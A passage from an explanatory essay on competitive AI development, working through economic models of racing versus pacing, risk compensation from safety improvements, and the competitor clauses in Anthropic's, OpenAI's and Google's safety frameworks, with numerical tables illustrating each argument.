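| Threshold for waiting alone, compared with waiting together | 33 times | 6.9 times |

When the risk is 25%, the contest for the prize also accounts for less of the gap between racing and the common rule, about 44% compared with 65% at the higher risk. The rest of the gap comes from each developer counting only its own share of the danger.

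If the risk from a takeoff at full speed is below about 12%, the model can't produce a research share of exactly 50% under any contest, because developers would exceed that share even with no prize for speed. Gan mentions surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the risk were 5% to 10%. Those surveys don't assume a takeoff at full speed, so the risk used in the model should be higher, but nobody knows by how much.

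The common rule is also not necessarily best for society. It looks better than it is because it leaves out customers who would have to wait years longer for better models, but it also leaves out the harm a catastrophe would do to people outside the companies, which makes it look worse.

### When pacing can last without a rule

In Gan's model, each developer chooses one research share and keeps it throughout, so developers can't punish a rival for speeding up. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two developers change speed at any time, which makes voluntary restraint easier to sustain.

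In the model, a developer's speed can range from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, which is less than 1. There is no danger as long as neither developer's capability exceeds what safety knowledge can support. Once the leader passes that threshold, a disaster that would end both developers' profits can happen at any time. Pacing means staying at the threshold by moving at speed g.

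A developer's progress in capability raises its own profits at rate α and lowers its rival's at a smaller rate, β. Each developer's profits therefore grow at α − β if both race and at g(α − β) if both pace.

Suppose the developers start level at the threshold, and the hazard is a constant λ whenever the leader is beyond it. With a discount rate of r, an income that starts at 1 and grows at rate x is worth 1/(r − x). A constant hazard has the same effect as a higher discount rate, so

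value of joint pacing = 1/(r − g(α − β))

value of joint racing = 1/(r + λ − (α − β)).

Pacing is at least as good when its denominator is no larger:

r − g(α − β) ≤ r + λ − (α − β), or λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the profit growth that both give up by pacing. Pacing leaves them jointly better off when the hazard they avoid is at least that large.

For example, if α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and r = 3, joint pacing is better when λ is above 0.5, which means more than a 39% chance of disaster in each unit of time spent beyond the threshold.

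| Hazard λ | Value of joint pacing | Value of joint racing | Stable conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.400 | 0.417 | Racing only |
| 0.9 | 0.400 | 0.345 | Racing or pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.400 | 0.313 | Pacing only |

Conduct is stable here if it is an equilibrium, whether or not the two developers would prefer another outcome. Stability and preference still share one cutoff. If joint racing is worth more than joint pacing, pacing isn't stable, because a developer that races alone gets at least as much as it would in a joint race, and so more than it would from joint pacing. The cutoff (1 − g)(α − β), or 0.5 in the example, is therefore also the lowest hazard at which pacing is stable.

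Racing remains stable up to a higher hazard, (1 − g)α, which is 1 in the example. A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up growth at the full rate α, without getting back the β it would gain if the rival slowed down too. When the hazard is between 0.5 and 1, the developers are in an assurance game, where each would rather they both pace but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone.

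The threat of a race keeps pacing stable in that range. Each developer paces as long as the other does, and a developer that breaks away loses the safe future it would have had. Gan's conclusion that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold therefore depends partly on ruling out such responses. Fudenberg and Koh's result is more hopeful, but it requires developers to notice a rival's speed and believe that the rival will respond to theirs.

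Pacing can also fail if safety research is far behind from the start. A leader in that position would have to pause for a long time while its existing models remained dangerous, and it may prefer to keep racing.

### Hidden progress

Developers usually have stronger models internally than they have released. Fudenberg and Koh therefore added a lag between developing a capability and releasing it. During the lag, a developer can race secretly and gain a lasting lead before its rival responds.

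In the example with a hazard of 0.9, their formula implies that pacing can survive a lag of up to about 0.6 units of time. If the lag is longer, each developer does better by cheating. At hazards below 0.5, pacing fails however short the lag is, and at hazards of 1 or more, it can survive any lag.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that independent evaluators working inside companies, such as METR's staff at Anthropic, could shorten the lag. To help with pacing, evaluators would have to tell a company's rivals how quickly it was advancing, and companies may consider this more sensitive than safety test results.

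### Why each developer may want to stop second

Faster news about rivals doesn't always help. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, July 2026) studies two developers that can permanently stop developing new technology. Only that development is dangerous in the model, so once both have stopped, they can safely keep earning from the technology they have.

If each developer sees immediately when the other stops, and both know that the other is rational, they don't race past the point where both would benefit from stopping together. Stopping together becomes harder when news of a stop takes time to arrive and each developer suspects that the other might never stop, whatever happens. In this model, trust is the chance that the rival is rational.

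The next table applies their formulas to one of their examples, with trust at about 8%. Racing in this example carries a 63% chance of disaster per unit of time, which is high enough that stopping can be worth the risk even at such low trust. The payoffs are multiples of current profit.

| Average delay before news of a stop arrives | Stop on an agreed date | Keep racing until news arrives that the rival stopped on that date | Stop first without an agreed date | Race forever |
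|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.51 | 1.42 | 0.86 | 1.18 |
| 1 | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 0.5 | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

If it takes a long time to get proof that the rival has stopped, a developer does best by stopping on the agreed date, because racing on while it waits would carry great risk. But racing forever is also stable, because neither developer gains by stopping first without an agreement.

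When the average delay falls to 1, a developer loses so little by waiting for proof that waiting is better than stopping on time. Both developers then wait, and no proof ever comes. Stopping first still isn't worthwhile, so both race until a disaster happens.

In this example, the agreement breaks down once the news delay falls below about 2.3, but stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the delay falls below about 0.56. At a delay of 0.5, stopping first is worthwhile because a rational rival will soon see it and stop too.

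Even then, two rational developers might race forever. Fudenberg and Koh put the upper limit on how often this happens at 90% of cases for a delay of 0.5. If trust were about 15%, the limit would be 23%.

The two papers support different kinds of monitoring. Pacing is easier to sustain when a developer that secretly speeds up is detected quickly, but quick detection of a developer that has stopped can tempt its rival to wait and see. An agreement binding both developers to stop at the same time would remove that temptation.

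The warning applies less directly to a temporary pause, because in the model a developer that stops can't restart. Fudenberg and Koh expect that if restarting were possible, the threat of renewed development might support either an earlier stop or a longer race.

### The pacing proposals of 2026

Employees of leading AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026, and 1,386 people had signed it by mid-September. According to Fudenberg and Koh, the statement urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace AI development. This was a more modest request than asking for an immediate slowdown, and a sensible first step if developers can't yet check one another's speed.

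In September, Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for slower progress in capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Sam Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. Amodei proposed three steps: independent evaluators inside companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries.

The evaluators are the only measure Anthropic committed to on its own. This is consistent with the models, because an evaluator can find problems at one company even if its rivals have no evaluators, while a company that slows down alone gives its rivals an advantage. Altman's promise to match the commitment is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI would also match a slowdown.

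The document that six companies signed at the White House later that month doesn't limit speed either. Gan concludes that the document would not slow the race in the model, because each developer would still gain as much by going faster.

Developers sometimes stop for their own reasons, as OpenAI did when it paused internal use of a model after incidents. Pausing to repair a faulty model can benefit a developer even if rivals do nothing in response, so it is poor evidence that a company would hold back a model that was working well.

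### Incumbents, foreign rivals and stored-up compute

Fudenberg and Koh note that critics of government intervention fear it would mainly protect the leading companies and their profits. In Gan's model, a common rule does benefit the leaders, raising each developer's expected payoff from 0.48 to 1.58. But the gain comes from a better chance of survival, since the prize stays the same size.

The model doesn't include prices, however, so it can't show whether companies that had agreed to slow down would also charge customers more. An equal limit would also keep the companies in the same order, which benefits whichever one is ahead when the limit begins. Gan argues for treating limits on research separately from agreements on prices or output, but doesn't claim that an exemption from competition law would be harmless.

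Foreign rivals are a harder problem, and Gan mostly leaves them out. If the third developer in the earlier table were abroad and kept racing, a rule binding only the other two would leave the chance of catastrophe at 39.5% instead of 5.8%. The domestic developers would be safer than in a full race, but the foreign one would probably win the prize.

By most estimates, the leading Chinese open-weight models are only months behind the American frontier. If American developers paused for a year and Chinese developers kept up their present speed, the Chinese developers would catch up well before the pause ended. But they might slow down too, because some of them are thought to learn partly by copying American models.

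In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, the leader waits for the follower to catch up, and then both go on together at a safe speed. This works only if the follower slows down once it has caught up. An American leader would therefore need some assurance that Chinese developers would slow down too, which domestic law can't provide.

Compute also accumulates during a pause. In Gan's model, it doubles every six months whatever developers do, and four times as much compute doubles the speed of research. If all three developers stopped capability research for a year at the start of takeoff, then returned to a research share of 50%, Gan's equations imply that they would finish after about 23 months instead of 18. The year-long pause would therefore delay them by only about five months.

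That matters because most of the danger comes near the end. Gan set up the model so that a year's pause with no growth in compute would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. If compute keeps growing, the same equations give about 52%, so the pause loses roughly a third of its benefit. A rule that also froze purchases of computing power could recover that third, though customers would then have less computing power to use during the pause.

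## When safer technology leads developers to move faster

Developers may also speed up because their models have become safer, an effect economists call risk compensation. Each new model carries some danger, which gives a developer a reason to hold back. A precaution that makes each model less dangerous weakens that reason, so the developer may build more models or release them more widely.

Suppose a developer takes one step a year, each with a 10% chance of disaster, and a new precaution cuts that chance to 5%. Total risk is roughly the risk per step multiplied by the number of steps.

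| Steps a year with the precaution | Total risk | Effect of the extra steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | None |
| 1.5 | 7.5% | They cancel half the gain |
| 2 | 10% | They cancel all of it |
| 2.2 | 11% | They leave risk higher than before |

In general, if a precaution divides the danger of each step by d and the developer takes m times as many steps, total risk is multiplied by m/d. The developer offsets part of the gain when m is between 1 and d, and all of it when m equals d. When m is greater than d, total risk rises. Multiplying slightly overstates the risk of several steps, because a disaster can happen only once. With exact probabilities, canceling the gain would take 2.05 steps.

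How far a developer speeds up depends on how it makes decisions. If it always accepts a 10% risk, it will double its steps and cancel the gain. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* instead describes a developer that will give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety. If that limit stays the same, a better precaution makes the developer safer.

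### Risk compensation without a rival

*Notes on risk compensation* (Trammell, 2024) shows that a precaution can backfire even with only one developer. In the model, outsiders do an amount S of safety work, and the developer then chooses a capability level C. The chance of avoiding disaster is e^(−C/S). The developer gets C + k if it avoids disaster and nothing otherwise, where k is the value of life without AI.

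Raising C by a small amount increases the developer's reward by a proportion 1/(C + k) and reduces its chance of survival by a proportion 1/S. The developer stops raising C when these proportions are equal, at C = S − k. In the next table, k is 1, and the last column adds a limit on capability.

| Safety work | Capability chosen | Chance of disaster | Developer's expected payoff | Chance of disaster if capability cannot exceed 1 |
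|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 1.00 | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 39% | 1.21 | 39% |
| 4 | 3 | 53% | 1.89 | 22% |
| 10 | 9 | 59% | 4.07 | 10% |

Without the limit, more safety work makes disaster more likely, even though each increase leaves the developer better off. Overconfidence raises the chance of disaster further, from 53% to 83% if safety work is 4 and the developer thinks it is 8.

These results hold only if the rewards of greater capability keep growing without limit, which Trammell considers unrealistic. When the rewards run out, more safety work lowers the risk, as in the last column. Aviation has followed a similar course. If aircraft still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would fly, so there would be fewer crashes. But once flying was safe enough to be popular, further improvements made each flight much safer, because passengers have little to gain from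 reckless flying.

### What competition adds

A developer with rivals has another reason to use safety improvements to move faster, since a more capable AI system may also win the race. Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe built the safety-performance tradeoff model to study this. Modeling Cooperation, which made an interactive version, explains the model in *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*. A curve shows the highest performance a developer can achieve at each level of safety. When every developer learns of a safety breakthrough, systems become safer at any given level of performance. Developers can then accept more risk to outperform their rivals, and competition can cancel the whole benefit.

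Safer technology lowers risk again once developers reach a performance boundary, beyond which better performance is too expensive. Suppose competing developers accept a 30% risk, each unit of performance adds 6 points of risk, and the boundary is at 10 units. The developers start at 5 units. If a breakthrough halves the risk per unit, they move to 10 units and the total risk is still 30%. If another breakthrough cuts it to 1 point per unit, they stay at 10 units and the total risk falls to 10%. Safety research may therefore help most when developers are so careless that they are already at the boundary.

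Total risk in the model can also end up higher than before the breakthrough. Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice, because this outcome requires the improvement to work at every level of performance and a particular formula for deciding who wins.

Some safety improvements involve no tradeoff. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example of having models write out their reasoning, which improves their performance and makes them easier to oversee.

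### When safety knowledge raises the risk between states

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states competing to deploy a powerful technology such as an AI weapon. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or, if it knows enough, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. Knowledge grows by chance over time, and a state that reaches the highest level can deploy the technology without risk. Enmity measures how bad losing is for each state, as in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues.

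In their numerical example, one state starts ahead, and the weaker version has a 5% chance of causing a disaster each time the leader deploys it. The next table shows the chance that the race ends in disaster, calculated with their formulas.

| Danger of the most powerful version | Overall risk when enmity is 0.3 | Overall risk when enmity is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | 4% | 24% |
| 18% | 9% | 19% |
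| 16% | 17% | 17% |
| 10% | 11% | 11% |

When enmity is 0.3 and the danger is 22%, both states wait while one is ahead, and they use the weaker version if the other catches up. At 18%, the leader deploys the weaker version immediately. Below about 17%, both states deploy their most powerful versions at once. Safety research that cuts the danger from 22% to 16% therefore makes a disaster about four times as likely. Even cutting the danger to 6% would leave the overall risk at about 6%, higher than the original 4%.

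When enmity is 0.6, the states deploy their most powerful versions at every level of danger in the table, so safer technology always helps. High enmity leaves less caution for safety research to undo, but it doesn't make the race safer. Because enmity reduces caution, a rival that is behind can be more dangerous than an equal one if it badly wants to win and its older technology gives it a reasonable chance.

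Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes either wait to share safety findings until the findings reduce the danger substantially, or work on making the weaker version safer. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) consider a bargain in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries in exchange. However, waiting gives up the benefits of publication described earlier, and it achieves little if developers would release their models anyway.

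### Evidence from driving and racing

The economist Sam Peltzman drew attention to risk compensation with a 1975 study of car safety. According to Trammell, Peltzman found that drivers largely offset the safety improvements of the time by driving more dangerously. Many later studies, including some follow-ups to Peltzman's, found little or no risk compensation. The evidence for a large effect is especially strong in NASCAR car racing.

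Trammell thinks this difference depends on how much people gain from taking risks. A racing driver who goes slightly faster may be much more likely to win, whereas an ordinary driver only saves a few minutes. AI development may be more like car racing when a small lead matters a great deal. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) finds that such races are usually more dangerous.

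Studies can miss risk compensation if drivers take years to notice that their cars are safer. That is a fair reason to be cautious about short studies, but it also makes the theory hard to disprove. Slate's *The Insidious Idea About “Safety” That Keeps Putting Us in Danger* criticises free-market advocates for using the theory to dismiss safety rules in advance. The road studies do not support assuming that a precaution will backfire.

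The online race experiment described earlier, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, is also a rough test. Players made only slightly more unsafe choices when the danger was much lower. When the maximum chance of a setback was 90%, 60% and 10%, their choices imply an average chance of about 50%, 34% and 6%, respectively. The players therefore kept most of the benefit of lower danger, although the groups were not closely matched.

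### What is known about AI

Nobody has measured risk compensation among AI developers. Trammell suggests that training models with human feedback may have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable models, but he doesn't claim to know how large the effect is.

The models that companies released in 2025 with extra safeguards against biological weapons fit this pattern. But these releases don't show that the safeguards raised the risk, because the companies might have released the models without them.

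Suppose a model has a 10% chance of causing serious harm if its developer releases it without safeguards, a 2% chance with them, and none if the developer keeps it private. If the developer would have released it anyway, the safeguards lower the risk by 8 percentage points. If the developer would otherwise have kept it private, releasing it with safeguards raises the risk by 2 points. On average, the safeguards reduce risk if the chance of an unprotected release was above 20%. Outsiders can't determine that chance from a company's statement that its safeguards justified a release.

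A reader of Trammell's post objected that developers were not yet holding back much for safety, so they had little restraint to give up. Trammell agreed that this was probably true in 2024 but thought it could well change. Developers have since shown some restraint. OpenAI, for example, paused internal use of a model after incidents. Resuming use with better safeguards was riskier than continuing the pause, but the model was probably safer than it had been before the pause.

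In Gan's model, racing developers sped up when safety research became more productive, but this offset only 26% to 34% of the gain. In the same model, extra safety spending without a limit on speed did much less than a common rule.

### Why a higher risk can still be worth taking

Releasing safer models faster also brings benefits sooner. In the opening example, suppose each step brings the public 10 units of benefit and a disaster would do 100 units of harm. Without the precaution, one step brings an expected benefit of 10 and harm of 10. With the precaution, 2.2 steps bring an expected benefit of 22 and harm of 11, so the public is better off even though disaster is slightly more likely.

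If a disaster would cause a harm of 1,000, each step still brings a benefit of 10 but an expected harm of 50, so every additional step makes the public worse off. The benefit and expected harm are equal when a disaster would cause a harm of 200. The argument from benefits is therefore strong for faults that society can repair and weak for catastrophes.

If a developer bore all the harm it caused and judged the danger correctly, a precaution could never leave it worse off, because it could always keep its old pace. A precaution can leave society worse off because a developer may ignore much of the harm to others or fear that a rival will speed up.

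### How limits preserve the gain

A limit on speed prevents developers from turning a safety improvement into faster progress. In the opening example, a limit of one step a year keeps the risk at 5%. A 5% limit on total risk has the same effect at first. But if another precaution halves the danger again, the risk limit allows the developer to take two steps a year, while the speed limit still allows only one and the risk falls to 2.5%.

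The choice is harder when nobody knows how well safety research works. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) points out that a ceiling on risk makes the length of the delay uncertain, while fixed shares of computing power set the dates but leave the risk uncertain. In his main scenario, development may last at most 30 months, and a developer needs at least 17.2 months of research, with all its computing power devoted to safety, to keep its final model under the ceiling. If safety research were half as productive, that research alone would take more than 34 months, and no policy could meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

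A risk limit also needs to cover total risk over time and across models. The AI Futures Project has proposed capping each company's existential risk at 1% a month, but a company that stayed at the cap for 30 months would have a 26% chance of causing a catastrophe. Similarly, a limit on the risk of each model doesn't limit a developer's total risk if safer methods lead it to release more models.

Better safety research can make it easier for developers to keep to a speed limit. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, developers that pace move only as fast as safety knowledge allows, so faster safety research lets them speed up without adding danger. In the earlier example with a constant hazard, increasing the speed of safety research from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the hazard needed to make pacing stable from 0.5 to 0.2. But if the hazard grows in proportion to how far developers go beyond the safety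 threshold, racing can remain stable even when safety research advances almost as fast as developers can.

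## Policies that depend on what rivals do

So far, developers have mostly set their own limits in their safety frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all written competitor clauses into theirs, which tie a developer's precautions to what its rivals do. Such a clause may let the developer relax a safeguard when a rival is careless, or require it to adopt a stronger one when rivals are careful. A clause that does little harm in one framework can do more harm once every developer has it, because each developer then responds to the others' responses.

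### Anthropic's change of default

Williams and Freund trace the escape clause in Anthropic's policy back to the first version, from September 2023. That version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, from October 2024, set a much weaker condition. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and it promised to press the US government to act.

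Version 3.0, from February 2026, instead separates a company plan, which Anthropic expects to carry out whatever others do, from a stronger set of recommendations for the whole industry. The plan includes keeping Anthropic's existing protections against help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic goes beyond the plan only in certain circumstances. The next table compares how the two versions apply when Anthropic has no clear lead.

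| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong evidence that all are careful | Strong safeguards | Strong safeguards |
| Little evidence either way | Strong safeguards | Company plan |
| Strong evidence that one is careless | May lower its safeguards | Company plan |

The case in the middle row probably matters most, because developers know little about one another's internal practices. Anthropic acknowledges that it often won't have enough information to tell whether the commitments that depend on its competitors' actions apply.

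Those commitments are in Appendix A. The first two concern "highly capable" models, which could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at up to five times the cost, or which help to double the pace of AI progress. In version 3.4, from July 2026, the appendix covers three scenarios:

- Anthropic is in the lead. It has a highly capable model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will delay development and release as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
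- Competitors have strong safety measures. Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make the same argument. It will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can.
- A competitor has a better safeguard. If Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match the result, but won't necessarily delay anything.

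The first commitment applies only while Anthropic has a significant lead. If a six-month lead counts as significant and a two-month lead doesn't, Anthropic would wait at most about four months while a rival kept advancing.

None of the three policies requires a delay when several developers are closely matched and one of them is careless, which is the situation that most worries people who write about racing. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it does not commit to doing so.

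Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written article relaying a Financial Times report, says Anthropic activated part of the policy in November. If that part is the threshold for highly capable models, the first two scenarios could now matter in practice.

### OpenAI's four conditions

In April 2025 OpenAI gave itself permission to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists four conditions. OpenAI would:

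- rigorously confirm that the risk landscape had actually changed
- publicly acknowledge the adjustment
- assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI also promises to share information to support the last point. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

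Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing even a model with "critical risk" if a rival had released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out anything above "medium". The clause is narrower than that suggests, because OpenAI must also meet four conditions, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them. Its internal safety advisers also consider the risk from rivals' models whenever they review whether safeguards are sufficient, and the four conditions don't apply to those reviews.

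In May, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach. In August, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework. By then it had paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. It estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored. OpenAI took these steps without waiting for rivals, so a developer can be stricter than its competitor clause requires.

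### What Google removed and what it kept

In version 2.0 of its framework, from February 2025, Google warned that its adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". Taken literally, that made the whole framework conditional on what other organizations did. Versions 3.0, from September 2025, and 3.1, from April 2026 and the latest that Google DeepMind lists, omit that sentence but keep the statement that some safeguards lose much of their social value unless others apply them.

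Google still considers rivals in some details of its policy, including when it decides whether a release adds much risk. Under version 2.0, Google might lower the recommended security for a model if it was no more capable than widely available models that had not demonstrably contributed to severe risks. Under version 3.1, Google may do so if the comparable public models have weaker security, which makes a rival's weak security a reason for less security at Google.

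When Google decides whether its safeguards against misuse are good enough, it may consider what other public models offer. Its equivalent criteria for models that can speed up or automate AI research don't include this comparison. The difference makes sense, because attackers can switch between companies' models, but a misaligned model inside Google could do damage however careless other companies were.

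### When every developer has a clause

The three companies' texts combine three simpler rules.

| Rule | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| Be careful if the others are | Anthropic's second scenario, and the sentence that Google later dropped |
| Stay safer than the worst rival | OpenAI's fourth condition. Google has a weaker version, which lets it treat security as adequate if it matches other developers' |
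| Add only a little to existing risk | OpenAI's third condition, and Google's comparison with public models |

The first rule turns the industry into an assurance game, so developers may all end up careful or all end up lax, depending on their evidence about one another. Suppose every developer is careful, and each has an 80% chance of convincing a given rival of this. A developer with two rivals then has a 64% chance of being convinced about both, and a developer with four rivals has a 41% chance of being convinced about all of them. A clause that requires strong evidence about every competitor can therefore go unmet even when all of them are careful.

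The default determines what happens after such a failure. If every framework worked like Anthropic's second version, developers would stay careful while the evidence was poor, but proof that one rival was careless could free them all to relax their precautions. Under frameworks like the third version, developers would all follow only their company plans when the evidence was poor, and a careless rival could not weaken their precautions further. How bad that outcome is depends on how much each developer has put in its plan.

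Under the second rule, the worst developer determines how far the others can lower their safeguards. Suppose three developers follow the rule and have safeguards that score 80, 70 and 60. The first two can cut theirs to 61. The third can't go lower because nobody is less careful, so the rule alone doesn't push anyone's safeguards below 60. But if a newcomer without the rule releases a similar model with safeguards of 20, all three can drop to 21 and still truthfully say they are safer than the worst.

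Mistaken estimates of rivals' safeguards can start a further decline. If each developer underestimates its rivals' safeguards by 5 points and stays 1 point above its estimate, a developer at 61 looks like 56 to a rival, which moves to 57. The first developer then estimates the rival at 52 and moves to 53, and the decline continues. OpenAI has promised to confirm a rival's conduct rigorously and to share evidence of its own conduct, which is sensible protection against this.

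Under the third rule, the additions to risk can compound, even though the rule looks the most cautious. If the chance of catastrophe starts at 10% and five developers in turn each raise the existing risk by a tenth, the risk grows as follows.

| Developers that have added to the risk | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 11% |
| 2 | 12.1% |
| 3 | 13.3% |
| 4 | 14.6% |
| 5 | 16.1% |

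Each developer can say that it raised the existing risk by only a tenth, but together the five have raised it by 61%, from 10% to about 16%. Measuring each addition against the original 10% would help a little, because five additions of one percentage point would bring the risk to 15%. Counting all additions against one shared allowance would help more. If that allowance were one percentage point, the first developer would use it up and the risk would stop at 11%.

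Developers already use fixed baselines to decide whether a model is dangerous. OpenAI measures a model's help to would-be weapon makers against the tools available in 2021, and Google measures misuse against a world without generative AI. They could judge safeguards against the same baselines, but both companies allow safeguards to be compared with whatever rivals have released since.

Anthropic may also argue that its own models add little to the risk that other developers already create. If it relies partly on that argument when the industry-wide risk is high, it must publish a comparison of its abilities and safeguards with competitors' and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major part in a decision, the board and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, must approve the risk report. Anthropic has also promised to acknowledge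 when it thinks a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms. These commitments would make the compounding easier for outsiders to see, but they don't stop it.

In Anthropic's third scenario, a developer promises to match a rival's better safeguard. This has the opposite effect, because the developer must then keep up with its most careful rival.

### The argument for staying at the frontier

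Behind these clauses is an argument that a careful developer should keep up with its rivals even if it thinks the whole industry is moving too fast. Laid out in full, it has five premises:

1. The total risk depends on what all developers do.
2. If a careful developer slows down, the others will carry on at nearly the same speed.
3. A developer at the frontier can do more to make AI safe than one that has fallen behind.
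4. This developer is more careful than those that would take its place.
5. Its presence does not speed up the race, or wear down its own precautions, by enough to cancel the benefit.

If all five premises are true, the total risk is lower when the developer stays. Anthropic states the first three fairly directly. It warns that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections "would set the pace", and responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It adds that this has not yet happened. Anthropic implies the fourth premise by counting itself among the responsible developers, and it says little about the fifth in the policy.

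The first premise is hard to dispute. The second is partly false in Gan's model of racing, where rivals also cut back their capability research when one developer slows down. The third is true of some work, such as finding out how the newest models misbehave. But a developer a few months behind can still study models that are almost as capable, and METR influences how companies manage risk without building frontier models.

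The last two premises have to be weighed together. Suppose developers A, B and C are equally likely to build a transformative system first, and each developer in the race beyond the first adds 3 percentage points to the risk of disaster. With all three racing, that risk is about 39%.

| Developer | Risk if it wins, before the effect of racing | Total risk if it alone leaves | Effect of its staying |
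|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 43% | 3.7 points lower |
| B | 30% | 38% | 1.3 points higher |
| C | 50% | 28% | 11.3 points higher |

A is right to stay. B is more careful than the average of its two rivals, but the harm from its speeding up the race outweighs the benefit of its care. Being somewhat more careful than rivals is therefore not enough to justify staying.

### If every developer reasons this way

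If B and C each mistakenly believe that they are in A's position, all three stay and the risk is 39%, compared with 20% if B and C left. The philosopher Derek Parfit studied this kind of failure in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He called a theory directly collectively self-defeating if, when everyone successfully follows it, each person achieves the aims it gives them less well than if nobody had followed it. Acting in one's own interest fails in this way in a prisoner's dilemma.

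The frontier argument fails in the same way if each developer's real aim is to win. But the argument's stated aim is to minimize total risk, and every developer could share that aim. Parfit argued that a theory which gives everyone the same aims can't be directly self-defeating. B and C don't successfully follow the argument by staying, because staying raises the risk they want to lower.

Parfit also described indirectly self-defeating theories, where people achieve their aims less well because they try to achieve them. This better describes developers that join a race to make it safer but misjudge how careful they are. Even without misjudgment, developers with a shared aim can get stuck in a race, as in an assurance game.

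A's argument for racing holds even though everyone would race if everyone reasoned this way, because the risk would rise from 39% to 43% if A gave up its place. But the argument should carry little weight with an outsider. In this example all three developers would make it and only one would be right, so someone who knew nothing else about a developer should give its claim a one-in-three chance of being true.

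### How outsiders could tell who is more careful

A developer's opinion of its own safety is no help, because a careless developer would also call itself careful. Independent comparisons are better, and the two described earlier both rank Anthropic first, but not far ahead of OpenAI. Such a small lead in safety might not outweigh even a modest acceleration of the race.

Safety choices that put a developer at a disadvantage are stronger evidence of care, since a careless developer would avoid them. Anthropic says it has applied safeguards when tests left it unsure whether a model had passed a threshold. OpenAI says it held back GPT-6.1 Astra to meet its safety standards and that its new requirements slow its releases. These are the companies' own accounts. If both are accurate, each company has less reason to claim that the other would be much worse.

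Outsiders can also test this argument. A developer that races only because its rivals are careless should slow down once it has a clear lead or the rivals prove careful, whereas one that races for profit would keep going and give another reason. Anthropic commits to passing this test in its first two scenarios, which makes them more valuable than their narrow wording suggests. However, Anthropic decides whether the evidence is strong enough to trigger them, and a company that prefers to keep going will find it easy to doubt that its lead is clear.

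Outside review could help with that. Anthropic must get an outside review of its risk report if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information. The reviewer must have no financial interest in Anthropic and can publicly criticise the company's reasoning. But a reviewer with access to only one company can't see how careful its rivals are, which it would need to know to check the fourth premise, because that premise compares them.

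### Helping a rival that gets there first

OpenAI's 2018 Charter contains a very different clause about competitors. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements, but said a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

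If every developer had such a clause and applied it honestly, the race would end as soon as a careful project was clearly ahead. The clause is also easier to apply than the frontier argument, because a developer has to judge only whether the leader is careful enough, not whether the leader is more careful than itself. In the example above, if B were about to succeed and both A and C stopped to help, the chance of disaster would be 30%, which is higher than if A had won alone but well below the 39% of the three-way race.

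The clause is weak because it applies only to rivals that are "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious". A developer that believes every rival is worse than itself can easily decide that none qualifies, and then the clause never applies. Two years is also a long time in an industry where leading companies are often only months apart, so developers may disagree about who is ahead.

### The dispute over version 3.0

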